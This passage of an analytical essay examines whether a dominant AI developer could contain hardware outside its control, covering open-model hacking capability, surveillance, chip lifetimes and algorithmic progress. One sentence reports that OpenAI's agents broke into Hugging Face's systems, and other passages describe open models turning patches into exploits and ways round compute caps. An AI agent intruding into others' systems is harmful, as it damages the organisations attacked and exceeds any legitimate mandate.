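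### The case for tolerating leftover hardware

A monopolist with better models and far more computing power might be able to stop whatever others tried with theirs. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 280,000 GPUs that volunteers lent to Folding@home at its peak would equal only 8,000 to 17,000 H100s if they were average gaming cards, or at most 1 per cent of OpenAI's total. Raw speed may understate the leader's advantage, because newer accelerators are especially good at running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

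Software security gives some evidence that the holder of the best model can defend others. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them severe. In April, after gaining early access to a stronger Anthropic model, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Attackers with weaker models could no longer use those bugs against people who had updated.

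The best open models trail the best closed ones at hacking. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October, after GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A six-month lag gives defenders about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can use a model equally good at finding them.

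### Harms where attack is easier than defence

Defenders also have to deliver the fixes, and a better model doesn't always help with that. Mozilla's code is public, so a fix can reveal the flaw before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Mozilla's access to a stronger model made no difference, because the attacker only had to act before the update arrived.

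The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the same disagreement among people who work on AI. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week.

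So far the public seems to have suffered little extra harm. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring about everyday crime. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only weeks by September, and such a poll would probably not detect a single serious attack on a power grid.

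Biology is a harder case for the monopolist, because nobody can roll out a vaccine overnight. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise a COVID-19 vaccine until December. A better AI system might shorten the design stage, but that was already the quickest part. The monopolist would do better to guard the physical steps of making a pathogen, for instance by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. This could make the leftover hardware much less dangerous, though it would not stop a state with its own laboratories.

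Small risks also add up across many people. If 10,000 people each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63 per cent. A defence that stops 99.99 per cent of attempts may therefore still fail, and extra computing power helps the defender only if it reduces the number of attempts or the chance that each one works.

### AI research on a few machines

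Barnett's warning about AI research done by inference alone depends on how much a few machines could do. Four Mac Studios writing 1.3 million tokens a day could produce many ideas and a lot of code, but they would be slow at long jobs. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network. At the speeds MindStudio reports for K3, the four machines would take between five days and eleven weeks to process that many, depending on how many of the tokens were read rather than written.

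Researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models. A small cluster can test some of these ideas on small models, but an improvement that works there may fail on larger ones. The monopolist could run far more automated researchers and test their ideas at full scale, so it would probably increase its lead over any rival working on home machines.

But each algorithmic improvement the rival found would still let the same hardware do more. The rival could also publish the improvement, and the monopolist could not recall it, just as it could not recall published weights. Nobody knows how much algorithmic progress a few machines could make, so this is the least certain part of the case for tolerance.

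### Many small users acting together

Inference suits scattered hardware much better than training does, because people who run separate copies of a model don't have to exchange data. Ten thousand owners of suitable cards could each run a 27-billion-parameter model and search a different program for flaws. They would have to divide up the work, but they could do that on an internet forum.

Laptops like the one jhammant tested generate about 22 tokens a second, so 10,000 of them could produce 19 billion tokens a day. An accelerator can do much more than a laptop because it processes many requests each time it reads the model from memory. If one H100 could generate 2,000 tokens a second, about 110 would match all 10,000 laptops. Even a large movement of volunteers could therefore do far less work than the monopolist.

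The whole stock of gaming cards, at 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents, has three to six times the computing speed OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Most owners would never join an attack, and cards with 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory would need smaller models. But criminals sometimes take over thousands of computers without the owners' knowledge, and they could use the better ones to run AI models for fraud or propaganda. The blogger jyn argues that GLM-5.3 Flash already lets almost anyone with some savings run cyberattacks day and night. The monopolist would have to deal with such attackers one at a time.

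### Watching people instead of chips

If the monopolist could neither withdraw the hardware nor tolerate what people did with it, it might try to monitor its users. Bostrom examines an extreme version of this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks what would happen if one were black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

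Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing it. In his best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and an electric current. Governments couldn't collect all the glass and metal, just as a monopolist couldn't collect every gaming card. He thinks preventing devastation by individuals and small groups could require the police to stop nearly every attempt in advance.

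Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings, and when it detects something suspicious, a human officer reviews them and decides what to do. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now, and he discusses the danger that it could support tyranny.

A monopolist might have enough computing power to monitor everyone. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 7.5 million H100s to examine one picture from each of 8 billion people every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, assuming 300 tokens a picture and 30 per cent utilisation. That is more than a third of the accelerators sold by the end of 2025. Such a small model would miss a lot, but the monopolist could use a better one for suspicious cases.

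False alarms would be a bigger practical problem. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have to investigate 800,000 innocent people daily. Running an AI model also looks much like any other work at a computer, so the system would need to interpret what was on the screen.

### Privacy and abuse of power

Surveillance changes how innocent people behave. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance, even though reading them was legal. Under a monopolist's surveillance, students and scientists, including those who would otherwise work on defences, might similarly avoid AI, biology or computer security.

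Watching everyone also gives officials many reasons to suspect innocent people. Human Rights Watch examined a police app used in Xinjiang, China, and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity (*China's Algorithms of Repression*, 2019). A monopolist looking for hidden chips would be tempted to treat high electricity use as suspicious too.

People who run a surveillance system can abuse it even in a democracy. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and in 1964 sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency listed 12 cases in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers, several of them to spy on partners. Other institutions eventually exposed the abuse at both agencies. A monopolist that controlled the courts, the press and the most capable AI might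 face no such check.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past dictatorships, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. He also warned that fear of other catastrophes could help such a government come to power. Scher and colleagues accept that even their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is greater without it. The risk would be greater under a monopolist than under the treaty, because a monopolist would use surveillance to protect its lead as well as to prevent disasters, and could describe any rival as a danger to the world.

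Surveillance would also be least effective in hostile countries, which a monopolist would have most reason to fear. Their governments wouldn't make AI researchers wear the monopolist's cameras, so the monopolist could watch people closely only in countries that it or a cooperating government already controlled.

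## How the problem changes over the years

Chips left outside a monopolist's control wear out, and they become a smaller part of the world's computing power as companies install new ones. But researchers also find ways to train equally good models with less computation, so each surviving chip can do more. By most estimates, training efficiency improves much faster than the chips wear out, so a monopolist probably can't make the remaining chips safe just by waiting.

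### How long accelerators last

Estimates of a GPU's working life range from 3 years to more than 9, according to Epoch AI. The low figure comes from a study of 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, where each GPU failed once every 2.9 years on average. The high figure comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run, where 268 GPU-related failures work out to one per GPU about every 9 years. Both figures probably understate how long chips last, because a GPU can often be used again after a failure.

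Epoch assumes that chips last 5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Using an average of 3 or 9 years instead hardly changes its estimate of how fast the world's computing power is growing, since most chips are new. But it greatly changes a forecast of how much of today's stock will survive. If all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were new at that point, about 500,000 would still work eight years later on Epoch's assumption, compared with about 15 million if the average life were 9 years.

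Hidden chips, which worry a monopolist most, may also last longest. Both studies followed machines that ran hard around the clock, but someone hiding chips could run them less, keep some as spares and repair broken servers with parts from others.

Companies also retire many chips that still work, because newer ones earn more from the same electricity. That difference matters less to an owner who isn't trying to make a profit. Sixteen H100s with their servers and cooling use about $19,000 worth of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a small bill for a government that wants its own AI.

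### How old chips lose their share

The total speed of Nvidia's AI chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year between 2019 and 2024. Epoch AI finds that at that pace, a generation falls below half of the total around four years after its introduction. Volta, the 2017 generation, made up 96 per cent of the total in early 2020, half in the spring of 2021 and 2 per cent by the end of 2024.

Epoch estimates that Volta's own computing power fell only about a quarter from its peak, so nearly all of the drop in its share came from the arrival of newer chips. That helps a monopolist that only needs to stay ahead, but not one that worries about the absolute number of chips.

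Old chips would also lose their share only if the monopolist kept building new ones. If it slowed production, for instance to save money once it felt secure, the chips outside its control would stay important for longer.

### Where retired chips go

Nvidia says older chips find new buyers. In his Princeton CITP post, Kshirsagar describes this argument as a cascade, in which a chip first trains frontier models, then runs finished ones, and finally does general scientific and technical computing. Each step can take the chip to a smaller owner, and each sale makes it harder to trace. For example, a cloud company might sell its servers to a regional data centre, which later sells them to a university or a dealer.

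Resold chips are probably a small part of the total. Epoch AI calculates that second-hand chips make up less than one-twelfth of all computing power if the average GPU stays in its first data centre for three years. One-twelfth of the stock at the end of 2025 would be nearly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 100,000 groups of 16. Epoch also found faster growth, of 3.3 times a year, for all makers' chips since 2022. At that rate, the limit would be about one thirty-sixth, or 35,000 such groups.

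These numbers will rise as companies retire larger generations of chips. Companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and if they retire them after three years, those chips would start reaching the second-hand market in 2028.

Kshirsagar doubts that the market could absorb so many old chips. A buyer needs power, cooling, networking and staff who can run the machines, and most companies that have these are selling old chips themselves. If he is right, companies will scrap or keep many of their old chips, and fewer will reach small owners. But any glut would make chips cheap for a rival that had a suitable building.

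A monopolist could prevent much of this spread without searching for chips, because five American companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It could require those companies to return old chips in exchange for new ones. Barnett similarly suggests that governments could limit direct sales of new chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from cloud companies.

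### Faster gaming cards, but little more memory for the money

Nvidia's launch prices and specifications give a rough idea of how consumer hardware has improved. The table compares three top gaming cards and two cheaper ones.

| Card | Launch | Price | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Memory | Speed per $100 | Memory per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | $1,499 | 71 | 24 GB | 4.7 | 1.6 GB |
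| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 165 | 24 GB | 10.3 | 1.5 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 210 | 32 GB | 10.5 | 1.6 GB |
| RTX 3060 | 2021 | $329 | 25 | 12 GB | 7.6 | 3.6 GB |
| RTX 5060 | 2025 | $299 | 38 | 8 GB | 12.7 | 2.7 GB |

The top card's speed rose by a factor of about 1.3 a year and its speed per dollar by about 1.2, though nearly all of the gain per dollar came between 2020 and 2022. Memory per dollar didn't improve for the top cards and fell by a quarter for the cheaper pair. Five cards are a small sample, and Nvidia also sells versions with more memory. Launch prices can be well below what people pay in shops, particularly during a shortage.

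Memory has been in short supply in 2026 because AI data centres are taking a growing share of what factories can make. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter, 6.6 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Peddie blames the cost of memory and other components, and says many people had bought early to avoid higher prices.

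Those early purchases were large. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* puts shipments for the first half of 2026 at 24.3 million, apparently up from 20.8 million a year before. Even after the weak third quarter, shipments for the first nine months were about 8 per cent higher than in 2025. So the shortage hasn't yet reduced the number of cards reaching the public this year, although Jon Peddie Research had forecast in *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased* that the market would shrink by almost 10 per cent.

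Peddie now forecasts that yearly shipments of graphics cards will fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. If they fell steadily, manufacturers would still ship about 110 million cards from 2026 through 2028. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gave an earlier forecast of 193 million cards installed by 2030. Neither forecast suggests that gaming cards will become scarce.

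The shortage may have more effect on what each card can do. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, says manufacturers may stop adding memory to new models for a while, or charge more for it. This would help a monopolist, since memory limits the size of the model a card can hold. It also suggests that a monopolist controlling the memory factories could restrain consumer hardware by buying most of their output.

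### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If that computation falls threefold each year, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. The studies Barnett cites give rates from 3 to 60 times a year, and other work gives lower ones.

| Study | Yearly improvement | What it measures |
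|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | about 3 times | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team (2025) | 16 to 60 times | Models from 2023–2025, including post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | about 2.1 times | Known improvements, extrapolated to 2023's training runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | under about 1.5 times | The same period, at very small scale |

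The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, and leaves out gains from later stages, such as teaching a model to reason. Even for pre-training alone, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. Epoch tried dozens and found that a wide range of rates fit the data.

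MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It fits a trend over time to the models that reached a given level of capability with less training computation than any before them. This measures how quickly other developers can catch up with a capability that someone has already demonstrated. These developers know the capability is possible, and they can often train on text written by a stronger model. If nobody counts the computation behind that text, the new model appears to have needed less computation than it did.

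A rate of 60 is unlikely to hold at every level of capability. If it had held at GPT-4's level since the model's release in March 2023, a single H100 could have trained an equally good model in about three days by the end of 2025. Nobody has publicly shown anything like that. At a rate of 3, the same training would have taken one H100 about 30 years, or 1,000 H100s about 11 days, which is much more plausible.

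In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular changes to measure how much computation each change saved, rather than comparing published models. Several changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding estimates from other research, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain for small models between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in Epoch's study.

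The paper attributes most of the difference to scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the advantage grew into the hundreds. Large developers may therefore have gained far more than small ones from better algorithms.

A monopolist's rivals would have small clusters, but even a cluster of 16 H100s is big enough to benefit from most of the improvements in the study. The smallest runs in this research used around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, and the "large" runs of 2023 used about 1.3 × 10^22. The cluster could do a run of the larger size in less than ten days. It might still miss future improvements that only work at a much larger scale.

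About 3x a year seems a reasonable middle estimate for algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give between 3x and 4x a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement may be partly luck. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6x a year, but it holds data and model size fixed, which leaves out some of the ways developers improve their models.

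*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both as the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of computation. A monopolist would need the first measure to predict when a small cluster could reach a known dangerous capability, and the second to predict what the same cluster might be able to do by then.

### When a small cluster could do a large training run

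A simple formula combines better algorithms with faster hardware:

training time in year *t* = initial training time ÷ (*a* × *h*)^*t*

Here *a* is yearly algorithmic progress, and *h* is the factor by which the speed of a cluster that the monopolist permits grows each year. If the permitted hardware doesn't change, *h* is 1.

A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 200 years to train a model that requires 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The table shows how long it would be before the same cluster could train an equally capable model in one year.

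| Algorithmic progress (*a*) | Hardware growth (*h*) | Years until training takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 1 | 1.3 |

The owner would still have to train for a year after that. Starting much earlier wouldn't help, because a later run with better methods would finish first. If *a* is 3 and *h* is 1, the owner would finish soonest by waiting 4.9 years and then training for 11 months, so the model would be ready after about 5.8 years.

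A limit of 16 H100-equivalents should keep *h* at 1, because it caps total computing speed rather than the number of chips, so an owner is allowed fewer chips as they get faster. The figure of 1.35, a doubling every 28 months, would apply if the monopolist limited the number of devices or exempted consumer hardware regardless of its speed. It is slightly higher than the figure of about 1.3 for top gaming cards since 2020.

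Attrition makes *h* less than 1, but doesn't change the result much. If every failure in the Titan study had destroyed a GPU, a hidden stock would have lost about 29 per cent of its chips a year. With threefold algorithmic progress, the effective training capacity of the remaining chips would still more than double every year, and the wait would grow from 4.8 years to 7. At Llama 3's failure rate, the wait would be 5.4 years.

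A rival that could link its clusters would get there much sooner. By the rough estimate given earlier, 100 small clusters could match GPT-4's training computation in a year, so they would need five years for 10^26 FLOP. After about 18 months of threefold annual progress, that would fall to one year.

The 10^26 FLOP figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. If *a* is 3, each tenfold change in the starting amount moves the date by about 2.1 years.

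Memory might limit the cluster before speed does. Developers often use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model with roughly 900 billion parameters. Training it in the usual way would take nearly 15 terabytes of memory, more than eleven times what the MIRI draft allows an unmonitored cluster. But if better algorithms reduced the computation 200-fold, the same ratio would give a model with about 65 billion parameters, which would just fit within the limit. It is uncertain whether a model that small could match one with 900 billion parameters.

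Data could also hold a rival back. Anyone can already download more text than the roughly 1.3 trillion tokens the smaller model would need. But if much of the progress came from better data, and the monopolist's own models produced the best data, outsiders might not be able to use those improvements. They could still generate training text with the open-weight models they already had.

### Three policies for new consumer devices

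The monopolist could let people keep buying ordinary gaming cards. Nobody would object and there would be nothing to enforce, but the cards people own would get faster over time. If the average card became about 1.5 times faster by 2030, in line with the difference between the cheaper pair in the table, 193 million cards would equal about 9 to 17 million H100s, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 million for the cards in use now. A large cluster would also need fewer cards, so suspicious purchases would be smaller and harder to notice.

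It could instead require controls in every new card, such as a licence for AI work. Barnett recommends a similar control for AI accelerators, a mechanism that owners can't turn off and that lets a chip work only if it proves its location. Extending this to gaming cards and replacing the existing cards would take about seven to ten years, longer than the 4.8 years in the example. Ansari repeats an estimate that developing such controls would take 18 months to four years. At Peddie's forecast of 33.6 million cards a year, manufacturers would then need more than five years to make enough replacements.

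Peddie thinks people rushed to buy graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026 just because they expected higher prices. An announcement that all cards made after a certain date would not run AI models would probably cause a much bigger rush and put millions more uncontrolled cards in people's homes. Old cards would also become more valuable, so owners would have a reason to repair them.

The third option is to cap the performance of consumer devices. American export rules already work somewhat like this. After the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 in 2023, Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which stayed within the limit. A worldwide cap would be easy to enforce if the monopolist controlled the factories, and it wouldn't need a secret mechanism in the card that owners could break.

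But a cap on speed would achieve little. With threefold algorithmic progress, holding *h* at 1 instead of 1.35 delays the one-year run by only a year, from 3.8 years to 4.8. Gamers would never get faster cards, and hardware makers would lose most of their reason to develop new ones. People would also keep their existing cards for longer, because a new one would be no better.

A cap on memory would probably be more useful than a cap on speed. It would limit both the models people could train and the finished models they could run, and gamers might mind it less, since many already use cards with only 8 gigabytes. It would also be less secure, because memory sits in separate chips next to the processor. Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes, twice the original amount. People can also get around a cap by using several cards together or by keeping part of a model in the computer's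 slower ordinary memory.

None of the three policies affects cards already sold. A monopolist might reasonably choose free sales with a memory cap for the sake of public support, but it would need another way to deal with improving algorithms.

### Whether a monopolist could stop algorithmic research

Slowing research would gain far more time than slowing hardware. If algorithmic progress fell from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the one-year run would be possible after 13 years instead of 4.8. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked hardware as only difficult to reverse.

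Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes their treaty harder to verify, including some work on machine learning. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett adds that only a fairly small number of people can currently advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them for a secret programme. But he says that researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections, that states could hide the work in classified laboratories, and that AI systems that can do research themselves would make watching human researchers much less useful.

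A monopolist would have an even harder time getting foreign researchers to cooperate, because it would be telling them to stop working on something it was pursuing itself.

Control of large clusters might slow outsiders without any policing. Gundlach and colleagues note that improvements that depend on scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without large clusters may never recognise them. They suggest that limits on computing power could therefore substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their evidence comes from small experiments and an extrapolation, and it covers only improvements up to 2023, so a monopolist couldn't rely on it. Many useful ideas, including most of those they tested, also work at a small scale.

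The monopolist's own research is a more serious problem. A treaty that worked would prevent better methods from being developed, but a monopolist that kept improving its algorithms would have to keep them secret. A method is easier to steal than a model, because its description may fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory. Suppose the monopolist's methods became three times as efficient every year for five years, while outsiders made no progress. The monopolist's methods would then be 243 times as efficient as the outsiders'. If those methods leaked, a run that would have taken 200 years on a small cluster would take ten months, and the monopolist would have no time to collect the hardware it had considered harmless.

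Secrecy can also give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that those countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. If a monopolist's researchers stopped publishing on a topic, rivals might learn where to look.

The monopolist could also stop its own research once it thought its lead was large enough. That would leave no newer methods to leak, but the monopolist would give up further improvements while outsiders kept catching up in secret.

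### Dangerous training on a single gaming card

As algorithms improve, a monopolist that insists on strict safety would have to keep lowering the size of cluster it leaves alone. If algorithms improve threefold each year, it could keep the example run at 200 years only by cutting the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four, which is barely more than one RTX 4090.

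According to Barnett, control through computing power would probably become infeasible if, for example, a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. There would be no large cluster or traffic between machines to detect.

On speed alone, an RTX 4090 would take about 19,000 years to do 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the same card could train an equally capable model in one year after a wait of about nine years. The wait would be seven years if the owner could then buy a newer card and cards became 1.35 times faster each year. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the wait with the existing card would be more than 24 years.

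These dates extend a trend well beyond what researchers have measured. They assume that a card could do with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP what now takes 10^26, but each capability must require some minimum amount of computation, which nobody knows. Memory would also be a much bigger obstacle for a single card than for a cluster. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a year on an RTX 4090 would suit a model of about 6.6 billion parameters, which would need roughly 105 gigabytes to train in the usual way, while the card has 24. Its owner could keep the rest in the computer's ordinary memory and accept slower training, or use methods that need less memory. Either might add years to the estimate, but a monopoly meant to be permanent would have to last much longer.
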